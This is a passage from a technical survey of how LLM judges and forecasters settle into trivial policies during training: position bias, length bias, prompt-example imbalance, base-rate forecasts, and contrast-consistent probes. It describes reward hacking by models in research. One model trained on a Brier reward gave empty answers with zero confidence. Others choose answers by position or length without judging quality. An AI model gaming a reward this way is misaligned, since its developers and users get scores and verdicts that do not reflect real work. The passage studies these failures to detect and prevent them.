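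The correction also depends on using the right class shares. Lu and colleagues left the benchmark unbalanced because they wanted the test data to reflect the class proportions in deployment, but they acknowledge that Chinese prosecutors publish decisions not to prosecute far less often than indictments. About 13.6% of the benchmark's cases ended without prosecution. The real share rose from 7.7% to 26.3% in the five years to 2022, according to official figures in China Justice Observer's *SPP Reports on Work of Chinese Procuratorates* (the SPP is China's highest prosecuting body). It was 28.3% in early 2023, according to China Justice Observer's *SPP Reports First Quarter 2023 Results*.

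If insufficient evidence explains the same share of non-prosecutions in reality as in the benchmark, it accounted for about 4.2% of all cases in 2022. The precision of the model trained at 55% would then be about 14% instead of 8%. A correction based on the 2018 figures would have been out of date by 2022, when the odds of non-prosecution were more than four times as high as in 2018.

Even with the right class frequencies, the corrected verdict is best only if all errors count equally. A lawyer who uses the model to find weak cases would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a weak case, and so would want a lower threshold for flagging one.

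### Verdicts that follow the examples in a prompt

A judge can also pick up class frequencies from its prompt, without any training. Developers often include a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a verdict, and the mix of verdicts may affect how the judge rates later answers. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this with LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model, as a judge of answers to questions about videos. The judge compares each answer with a reference answer, without access to the video, and outputs "Yes" or "No".

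The experiment used 200 questions from each of two collections, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Another model wrote the answers, which stayed the same while the judge's four examples changed, so any change in the verdicts came from the examples. Two people marked every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another language model settled their disagreements. In the table, discrimination is calculated from the error counts, with the human verdicts as the labels.

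| "Yes" among the four examples | NExT-QA: accepted | False accepts / false rejects | Discrimination | MSVD-QA: accepted | False accepts / false rejects | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 0.36 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 | 0.34 |
| Two (set A) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 0.17 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 | 0.21 |
| Two (set B) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 0.30 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 | 0.35 |
| Three | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 0.18 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 | 0.19 |
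| Human verdicts | 56.5% | | | 63.5% | | |

With three "Yes" examples, the judge accepted 29.5 percentage points more answers than people did on NExT-QA and 19.5 more on MSVD-QA. With three "No" examples, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate. In this experiment, unbalanced examples could make a system look better than it was but not worse. Developers who choose good answers as the judge's examples will tend to create the imbalance that inflates scores.

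Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards accepting, so "Yes" examples add to the bias while "No" examples must first cancel it. For this to produce the pattern in the table, many answers would have to lie just below the judge's threshold for acceptance and few just above it. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", which would show directly whether this is the case.

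With 200 questions, the sampling error in an acceptance rate is about 3.5 points, too small for the choice of questions to explain the jump. But the evidence is thin, because the jump comes from one set of four examples, and the lack of a jump in the other direction also comes from one set. The second collection adds less evidence than it seems to, because it uses the same sets. On NExT-QA, the correlation between the share of "Yes" examples and the acceptance rate is 0.76 with all four sets, but −0.99 without the set that has three "Yes" verdicts.

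That set also has two questions about the order of events and one about causes, while the others have one about order and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues consider this an unlikely explanation, since accuracy differs by only about 9 points between question types. They also point to tests with a single example, in which sets with a "Yes" example led to more acceptances on average than sets with a "No" example, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. But this comparison had only two sets on each side, and on NExT-QA one of the "Yes" sets scored slightly below one of the "No" sets. Across all five single examples they tried, the acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71%, so the choice of example can matter more than the average difference between "Yes" and "No" examples.

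They advise balancing the examples, repeating the evaluation with at least four different sets, and checking the judge against people. They also recommend calibration methods that subtract a model's general preference for one label, but did not test them. Balanced examples may have worked well here partly because people accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of the answers, close to the 50% in the examples. The experiment does not show whether balanced examples would make a judge too lenient where only one answer in ten is right.

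## Judges of pairs that choose by position

Many judges are pairwise, meaning that they read a question and two answers and choose the better answer. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant way to train such a judge is reinforcement learning with the usual judging reward. The null policy is to always choose the answer in the same position, such as the first.

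### What a fixed place earns

"Always first" earns 0.5 when the order is random, and 0.8 when the better answer comes first in four pairs out of five.

In some test sets, the better answer is usually in the same position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a judge called RRM-7B was right on 75.8% of the pairs in PPE-IFEval, a test of following instructions, but on only 29.6% after every pair was swapped. A gap this large can arise only if the better answer is usually in one position and the judge favours that position. Across the two runs, every pair appears once with the better answer first and once with it second, so the two accuracies add up to the true positive rate plus the true negative rate (counting "first" as the positive verdict). The judge's discrimination is therefore 0.758 + 0.296 − 1,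 or about 0.05, barely above the zero it would score by always choosing the same position.

Randomising the order of the answers removes the gain from choosing by position, but it doesn't penalise the habit. When a judge can't tell which of two answers is better, always choosing the first is right half the time, the same as choosing at random. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge of answers that contain images. The labels were balanced, but the judge chose the first answer about twice as often as the second until they added a reward for consistency.

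### Verdicts that change with the order

In *J4R* (2026, first released in 2025), Xu, Zhou and colleagues measured this problem by showing each pair to a judge twice, the second time with the answers swapped, and counting how often the judge chose the same answer. They call this share consistency. Across 11 judges, it was much lower on JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard reasoning questions, than on three easier benchmarks. Reinforcement learning had not solved the problem, since the RL-trained judge RM-R1-32B chose the same answer in only 66% of the 1,483 pairs in ReasoningJudgeBench, a benchmark the researchers built. They conclude that judges guess at random when the task gets too hard.

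A preference for one position also lowers consistency. When the order is swapped, a judge that guesses at random picks the same answer half the time, while one that always chooses the first position never does. Consistency well below 50% therefore points to a position preference. Above 50%, it helps to check which position wins when the verdict changes, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) does, because guessing would favour both equally. In a test on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent judgments. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one it chose whichever came first. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38, which is closer to guessing. Indecision and a position preference can also occur together. *Pair Difficulty Matters* finds position bias mostly on close pairs, where a judge that can't decide may fall back on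 the position it prefers.

Guessing also doesn't explain many of the errors on ReasoningJudgeBench. CompassJudger-7B, which Xu and colleagues later trained further, was right in both orders on 37.7% of the pairs, changed its choice on 31.4%, and was wrong in both orders on the remaining 30.9%. If it knew the answer to some pairs and guessed at random in each order on the rest, it would have to guess on 63% of all pairs to change its choice on 31.4%, and it would be wrong in both orders on only 16%. The actual 30.9% is about twice that, so the judge often chose the same wrong answer regardless of its position.

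### Both orders in one group

The training method in *J4R* is a version of GRPO that puts both orders of a pair into one group. The judge gives 16 verdicts on each order. Each verdict receives the sum of two advantages, one from comparing it with the 16 verdicts on the same order and one from comparing it with all 32.

The pooled comparison can provide a signal where ordinary GRPO provides none. Suppose the judge chooses the first answer all 32 times. All the rewards within each order are then equal, so the advantage computed within that order is zero. In the pooled group, half the rewards are 1 and half are 0, so choosing the first answer gets an advantage of +1 where that answer is better and −1 where it is worse. Unanimous groups are common in practice. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, report that when they trained a pairwise judge, all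 samples chose the same side in 78% of the groups. They kept a signal in these groups by also rewarding accurate scores for the two answers.

Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B on 10,000 pairs, each with one right and one wrong solution, and compared several ways of handling the order of the two solutions. They report the consistency and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. The last three columns of the table can be calculated from these two figures if every output contains a verdict. Average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in the two orders.

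| Training | Right in both orders | Changes with the order | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 31.4% | 30.9% | 53.4% |
| GRPO, one order per pair, places balanced | 41.3% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 53.6% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples, twice the training time | 42.0% | 22.1% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| Pooled comparison only | 38.0% | 31.4% | 30.6% | 53.7% |
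| Pooled and within-order comparisons | 45.0% | 19.5% | 35.5% | 54.8% |

The full method beats balanced GRPO by 3.7 points on the researchers' own measure, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, with the same training compute. But its average accuracy is only 1.2 points higher, about the size of the sampling error. Compared with the untrained judge, the share of pairs whose verdict depends on the order fell by 11.9 percentage points, while the share right in both orders grew by 7.4 points and the share wrong in both by 4.6. Training made this judge much more consistent across orders but only slightly more accurate. The method improved accuracy more for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, whose average rose from 51.3% to 54.8%.

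The choice of measure also changes how the judge compares with larger ones. RM-R1-32B is right in both orders on 46.4% of the pairs, close to the new 7-billion-parameter judge's 45.0%. But RM-R1-32B has a higher average accuracy, 63.2%, because its errors more often change with the order. A user who asks for both orders can discard verdicts that change, but can't detect errors that stay the same.

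The pooled comparison alone left the judge almost unchanged by training. Xu and colleagues attribute this to right verdicts in the harder order getting too little credit when the group also contains many right verdicts from the easier one. Their worked example uses intermediate rewards, which their scheme doesn't produce. Suppose instead that rewards are 1 or 0 and a judge chooses the first answer in 12 of 16 samples in each order. Its four right verdicts in the harder order get +1.73 from the within-order comparison and +1 from the pooled one. That difference would explain slower learning, but it hardly explains why the judge barely changed.

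### Paying only when both verdicts are right

In one version of the training in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses the better answer in both orders. Let t be its chance of being right when the better answer comes first, and s its chance when the better answer comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the expected reward is t × s, whereas the usual reward on balanced data averages (t + s) / 2.

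A judge that always chooses the first answer has t = 1 and s = 0, so its reward is 0. A coin toss earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a judge that is always right earns 1. A null policy that chooses the first answer with probability a earns a × (1 − a), which is highest at a = 0.5, so any preference for one position now lowers its reward. But the reward can't correct a judge that already chooses the first answer every time, because all its samples earn 0.

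Kumar and colleagues add up the reward differently. Their judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and another 1 if it prefers the same answer after the two answers swap places, whether or not that preference is correct. To save computation, the judge repeats only the last part of its analysis after the swap. The table compares the three rewards, leaving out bonuses for format. L is the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better.

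| Policy | Usual reward, random order | Both verdicts must be right | Right verdict plus consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always the longer answer | L | L | L + 1 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Whitehouse and colleagues tested the second of these rewards with Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs, a judge trained on both orders with the usual reward changed its choice between orders on 36.8% of the pairs and was right in both orders on 39.1%. A judge trained with the both-orders reward changed its choice on 28.7% and was right in both orders on 43.9%. Average accuracy over the two orders was 58.8% with the usual reward and 58.3% with the both-orders reward, so here too the judge became more consistent but not more accurate.

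They also trained a judge that never sees two answers together. It scores each answer separately from 0 to 10, and earns a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. The order of the answers can't affect this judge, and giving every answer the same score produces ties, which earn nothing. It ranked 53.8% of the pairs correctly and gave equal scores on 9.4%. On the strict both-orders measure, that is far better than either pairwise judge. If ties count as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as theirs.

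### Rules that survive every swap

A judge that always prefers the longer answer chooses the same answer in both orders and so passes every swap test. Even when length is unrelated to quality, so that L is 0.5, this rule earns twice as much as a coin toss under the both-orders reward, whereas the two earn the same under the usual reward. The both-orders reward therefore creates a new incentive for a judge that can't tell which answer is better to choose consistently by some feature of the answer itself, such as length or a confident tone.

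The results in *J1* are compatible with this, since the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose from 24.1% to 27.4% with the both-orders reward. But a judge that repeated its honest mistakes more consistently would produce the same rise. Results on ReasoningJudgeBench can't answer the question for the judge in *J4R*, because the benchmark's builders chose pairs of similar length to make the test harder. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own method, since a judge could earn the consistency reward with a coherent analysis unrelated to the images.

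Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested judges for twelve biases, including position and length. They take the pairs that a judge first gets right, add a misleading feature, and measure how many verdicts become wrong. For length, they shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one. For position, they move the better answer from first place to second. Auto-J-13B, whose developers trained it on both orders of each pair, got 15.5% of these pairs wrong in the position test and 73.8% in the length test. A judge that leans towards second place would also make few errors when the better answer moves there, so Auto-J's low figure in the position test rules out a strong preference for first place but not one for second.

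To reduce such biases, Zhou and colleagues added training pairs in which a misleading feature favours the wrong answer. For many of the biases, GPT-4o wrote plausible but faulty answers that carry the feature. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and the usual judging reward, using one added pair for every four ordinary ones. Across the twelve biases, the model lost 26.9% of its right verdicts before training, 20.7% after the same training without the added pairs, and 10.8% after training with them.

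The added pairs lowered the scores on four general benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.7 points. When there were as many biased pairs as ordinary ones, the share of verdicts lost was no better, at 11.9%. The score on RMB, one of the four benchmarks, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

The judge may also have learned to count the features against an answer. After training, it was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of those with a misleading feature, whereas a judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. In the added data, the wrong answer always has the misleading feature, such as greater length, so the judge can earn a reward by rejecting the longer answer. The length test has the same design, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score. Part of the gap may also arise because the researchers kept only those rewritten pairs on which a stronger model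 confirmed the original label, and these may be easier to judge.

Developers could extend a both-orders reward to length by rewriting each pair so that the better answer is longer in one version and shorter in the other, and rewarding the judge only if it is right on both. A judge that always chose the longer answer, or always the shorter one, would then get no reward. But rewriting answers, unlike swapping them, may change their quality, so developers would have to recheck the label of each rewritten pair. The method would also work only for features that they had thought of.

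## Probability forecasts that repeat the base rate

Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict, such as a 30% chance that an event will happen or that an answer is right. Their reward usually comes from a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probability with the outcome. The null policy states the same probability every time, and the best constant is the base rate.

### What a constant forecast scores

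The most common rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome y, where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

Brier score = (f − y)²

Lower is better, so developers use the negative of the score as the reward. Suppose 35% of questions resolve "yes". A judge that always forecasts 0.35 scores 0.65² on those and 0.35² on the others, which averages 0.35 × 0.4225 + 0.65 × 0.1225 = 0.2275. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25, and always "no", a forecast of 0, scores 0.35. In general, if a share p of questions resolve "yes", a constant forecast f scores

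p × (1 − p) + (f − p)².

The best constant forecast is therefore p itself, which scores p × (1 − p), and a judge has to score below that. Guessing at random is worse. A judge that forecasts 1 on a random 35% of the questions and 0 on the rest scores 0.455.

The formula also holds for a single question if p is the chance that the event will happen. The expected score is best when the forecast equals that chance, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper, but *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that it is no longer proper if developers set a minimum for that probability to avoid infinite penalties.

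The usual judging reward is not proper, because it is highest when the judge puts all its probability on the more likely verdict. *SanSi* (2026) fixes this by subtracting the probability that the model gave to its sampled answer. Suppose an event has a 35% chance and the model answers "yes" with probability f. A sampled "yes" then earns 0.35 − f on average and a sampled "no" earns f − 0.35, so training stops changing f when it reaches 0.35. Without the subtraction, the two answers earn 0.35 and 0.65, and training lowers f until the model always answers "no".

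### Calibration without information

Forecasts are calibrated if events with a forecast of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other value. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 separates calibration from information. It sorts the questions into groups that received the same forecast. If a group holds a share w of the questions, received the forecast f, and resolved "yes" at a rate o, then

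Brier score = Σ w × (f − o)² − Σ w × (o − p)² + p × (1 − p).

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how much the groups' outcomes differ from the base rate. The last term, the uncertainty, depends only on the questions.

A judge that always forecasts the base rate puts every question in one group, in which f, o and p are all equal. Its calibration error is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is also zero, so its forecasts give no information about which events will happen. The table compares it with judges that split the same questions into two equal groups.

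| Forecasts | "Yes" rate in each half | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.35 | no split | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 0.45 and 0.25 | 45% and 25% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.2175 |
| 0.55 and 0.15 | 55% and 15% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1875 |
| 0.85 and 0.05 | 55% and 15% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.2375 |

A judge scores better than the base rate if its resolution exceeds its calibration error, so any real information improves a calibrated judge's score. Under the usual judging reward, the judge in the second row would gain nothing from its information, because "no" is the more likely outcome in both halves. The judge in the last row has as much information as the one above it, but is so overconfident that it scores worse than the constant forecast.

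A reward for calibration alone would give the first three judges the same perfect score. The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts forecasts into bins, usually ten, and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the "yes" rate in each. A constant forecast at the base rate has an ECE of zero, so a judge that already gives it cannot increase its reward by reading the questions.

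A model that states its confidence in its own answers can also change the uncertainty term. Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier reward alone, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, a shortcut that Tan and colleagues also saw. Because every answer was wrong, no uncertainty was left, and the model's Brier score and ECE were both zero. Forecasters of elections or football matches cannot do this, because their forecasts don't affect the outcomes.

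### Training on real events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast events, with the negative Brier score as its reward. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and 100,000 more that a language model generated from sources such as news articles. The model read headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability. It saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repetition would have let it memorise the outcomes.

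On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the untrained model scored 0.215 and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. The trained model, with seven forecasts combined for each question, scored 0.190, and its ECE fell from 0.089 before training to 0.062. The market's prices scored 0.151.

Turtel and colleagues use a constant forecast of 50% for comparison, which scores 0.25. The base rate is a stronger baseline, but they don't report the share of questions that resolved "yes", which is needed to calculate its score. If that share is p, always forecasting the base rate scores p × (1 − p), so the trained model, at 0.190, beats it if p is between 25.5% and 74.5%. At 35%, the model's margin would be 0.0375. At 20%, the base rate would score 0.16 and beat every model they tested.

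They also simulated a one-share bet on every question, and the trained model made $52 on stakes of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. A bettor who always forecast 35% would have bet "no" on all of these, and would also have profited if the market overpriced "yes" on them. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the model's forecasts contained information about individual questions if such a bettor would have earned less.

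Two later sources allow a direct comparison with the base-rate forecast. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions from news events, using five different proper scoring rules as rewards. They report that 28.5% of their 965 test questions resolved "yes", so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204. *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports the base-rate forecast's score. The table converts the recipe's rewards to Brier scores.

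| Model, trained with a Brier reward | Base-rate forecast | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.204 | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.229 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.229 | 0.205 | 0.153 |

All three models beat the base rate before training, and training widened the margin. For GPT-OSS-120B, the decomposition allows a rough split of the gain between calibration and resolution. The squared ECE is a lower bound on the calibration error of the binned forecasts, and equals it if the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency is the same size in every bin. The ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.057, which suggests that the calibration error fell from about 0.012 to 0.003. The resolution would then have risen from about 0.030 to 0.042, so somewhat more than half of the improvement came from more informative forecasts.

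It is less clear how much Qwen3-32B learned beyond the base rate when Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) rewarded it with the log score in *Future-as-Label*. On 500 generated questions, its Brier score improved from a weak 0.243 to 0.198. The paper does not give the share of "yes" outcomes. If it was 28.5%, as in the later test set that followed the same procedure, a constant forecast of 28.5% would have scored 0.204, so learning only the base rate would have produced 87% of the improvement.

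Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, evaluates a constant forecast in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026). It rescales the log score so that always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the "yes" rate in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. GPT-OSS-120B with Mantic's research tools scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 after, so the constant forecast scores nearly half as much as the trained model.

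### Confidence in a model's own answers

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The model's reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third.

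On HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, a model trained only for correct answers was right 63.0% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would get the same score, because its Brier score would equal its share of wrong answers. Adding the Brier term left accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1% and improved the Brier score to 0.21 and the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03.

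Damani and colleagues don't report what a constant confidence would score, but this can be calculated from the accuracies. The table shows the results for the model trained with the Brier term. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A constant confidence ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

| Test set | Accuracy | Constant confidence | Model's Brier score | AUROC |
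|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.235 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | 44.4% | 0.247 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.238 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.248 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.243 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.118 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.079 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.106 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The model beats the constant on both versions of HotpotQA and on TriviaQA, roughly ties on MATH-500, and loses on the other four. Its AUROC is above 0.5 on every dataset, so its confidence always carries some information about which answers are correct, but its overall confidence is often wrong on unfamiliar questions. A Brier score can be misleading unless it is compared with the constant's. On CommonsenseQA, the model trained only for correctness was almost always close to 100% confident and was right 90.8% of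 the time. It scored 0.09, about half the score of the model with more informative confidence, even though lower Brier scores are better.

These constants are hard to beat because choosing them requires knowing the accuracy on each new set in advance. Over the six sets other than HotpotQA, weighted equally, the best single constant is 56.2% and scores 0.246, while the model averages 0.21. Some of the model's advantage may come from recognising which kinds of question are hard, which a judge could do by memorising one base rate per topic, without examining the answer. Damani and colleagues have some evidence that their model does more than this. For the same question, its confidence varied more across 16 different solutions than across 16 analyses of one solution.

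*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that a reward combining accuracy with a Brier term worked best for open-ended questions about events. Training for accuracy alone produced confidence estimates that scored worse than a constant.

When a reward adds a proper score for confidence to a point for a correct answer, the choice of score matters. With the log score instead of the Brier score, an honest attempt earns more than a certainly wrong answer given with confidence 0 only if the attempt has more than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this by training models to guess the next draw from five options. The model trained with the log score gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time, while the one trained with the Brier score guessed right 34.4% of the time. The log score did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA.

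### Why training can stall near a constant

In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) warn that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage base-rate policies in some training setups. One of Damani and colleagues' comparison runs came close to such a policy. They started from the model trained for correctness and used the Brier reward to train only its analysis and confidence, not its answers. On HotpotQA, the resulting model had a respectable ECE of 0.08, but its AUROC was 0.53 and its Brier score was 0.24, no better than the 0.236 of a constant forecast. They suspect that the starting model's outputs varied too little for further training to be effective.

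Noise is another obstacle. Suppose the base rate is 35% and the evidence in one question raises the chance to 45%. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.45 beats a forecast of 0.35 by 0.12. If it doesn't, the forecast of 0.45 loses by 0.08. The event doesn't happen 55% of the time, so the base rate scores better on most single questions. On average, though, the forecast of 0.45 gains 0.45 × 0.12 − 0.55 × 0.08 = 0.01. This gain reaches twice its standard error after about 400 such questions, or about 9,000 if the evidence moves the chance by only two points. Sampling more forecasts per question doesn't help much, because they all share one outcome. The base rate is easier to learn because every question provides evidence about it, whereas a particular clue may appear in only a few. Rubruck and colleagues saw the same order of learning in their supervised networks.

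Ordinary GRPO adds a distortion when it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of two forecasts, the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between them. The gain of 0.12 and the loss of 0.08 then count equally, and the forecast of 0.45 gets an average advantage of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. The lower forecast has the higher average advantage for any event with a chance below 50%, so training pushes the forecast towards 0 even when the true chance is 45%. Larger groups behave the same way if their forecasts are close together. The division undoes the benefit of a proper rule and favours extreme forecasts, much as the usual judging reward does.

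Turtel and colleagues saw this drift in the Polymarket study. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model is not properly searching and reasoning. Damani and colleagues, Mantic, and the comparison of five scoring rules all leave the division out.

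In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), Levy trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters on questions with known outcomes and gave them a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia pages. The models consistently ended up at a different constant, forecasting 50% for every question, which scores 0.25. Levy attributes this to the noise in single outcomes and, in a note added in October 2026, regrets having kept the division.

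The division would push forecasts towards 0 or 100%, so it does not obviously explain a constant 50%. A preference for round numbers might explain it. If a model mostly samples forecasts of 0, 50% and 100%, then 50% has the best expected score of the three for any event with a chance between 25% and 75%. Once all the samples are 50%, their rewards are equal and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so the model never reaches the base rate. A record of the forecasts sampled early in training would test this. Mantic's system is less prone to such ties because its model describes a probability distribution over when the event will happen, and a program calculates the forecast from that distribution, so eight samples almost never agree exactly.

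Levy measured the effect of noise separately, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded for coming close to the true answer. A second was rewarded for coming close to a random outcome of 0 or 100, with the true answer used as the percentage chance of 100. A third was rewarded only for format. After 512 examples, average correctness was about 0.75 with the true answers, 0.65 with the random outcomes and 0.675 with the format reward, so the second model had learned nothing useful from the noisy outcomes. With so few examples, this result fits the arithmetic above and does not show that models can never learn from outcomes.

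One way to deal with the noise is to use market prices as the target instead of outcomes. Levy did this with 512 Polymarket questions, using a log score averaged over the market's probabilities. Always answering 50% earns −0.69 on this score. The smallest model started well below that, at −1.66, and improved to −0.42. However, a model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes. Another way is to collect more outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates about 2,000 questions a day and trains on each after the event resolves.

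### When the base rate is the right answer

If the input contains no information about the outcome, the base rate is the best possible forecast. A judge asked whether a fair die will show a six should always answer one in six. If the evidence is weak, the best forecast is close to the base rate. The overconfident judge in the earlier table forecast 0.85 and 0.05 and scored 0.2375. Moving both forecasts halfway towards the base rate of 0.35 gives 0.60 and 0.20 and improves the score to 0.19, well below the constant forecast's score.

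Forecasts that move towards the base rate during training may therefore be improving. When Turtel and colleagues compared scoring rules, the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, as they should when most events don't happen. The models also became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. Under the Brier reward, the AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.751, whereas it would have fallen to 0.5 if the model had simply given every event the base rate.

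A forecaster that relies on the base rate also needs the right one, though a small error adds little to the Brier score because the error is squared. Using the 27.0% "yes" rate of the training questions on test questions with a rate of 28.5% adds only 0.0002. A shift as large as the one in Chinese non-prosecution rates, from 7.7% to 26.3%, would add 0.035, nearly as much as the 0.039 by which GPT-OSS-120B beat the base-rate forecast after training with the Brier reward.

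## Judges trained without labels

The judges described so far learned from labels, such as an answer key or the outcome of an event. For some tasks, people cannot supply reliable labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025). The annotators were right 60% of the time, while a language model trained without labels was right about 80%.

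Training without labels rewards a verdict for fitting other verdicts, such as those on the opposite statement, those on similar items, or those of another judge. The reasoning is that correct verdicts agree because they reflect the same facts. But a judge that gives the same verdict on everything also agrees perfectly, so it earns the maximum reward if only agreement counts. Each method therefore needs something extra to exclude constant verdicts.

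### A statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. The model reads each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe, which is a small linear classifier, converts the activations into two probabilities: p⁺ that the "Yes" statement is true, and p⁻ that the "No" statement is true. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

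consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The table gives the loss per question for several probes.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Every statement false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

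The consistency term alone would allow a probe to assign 0.5 to every statement, but the confidence term rules this out. If a probe gives both statements in a pair the same probability, its lowest possible loss is 0.2, at a probability of 0.4. But a probe that answers "Yes" to every question has a loss of zero.

A step before training prevents a linear probe from answering "Yes" to every training question. Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, and do the same for the "No" statements. The probe's average score, before conversion to a probability, is then the same for both kinds of statement. The probe answers "Yes" when the "Yes" statement scores higher than the "No" statement, so if it answered "Yes" to every training question, the "Yes" statements would have a higher average score.

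Across five models and ten datasets with balanced labels, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that made half their answers "Yes". A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS splits the questions into two groups without showing which group's answer is "Yes", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the higher score.

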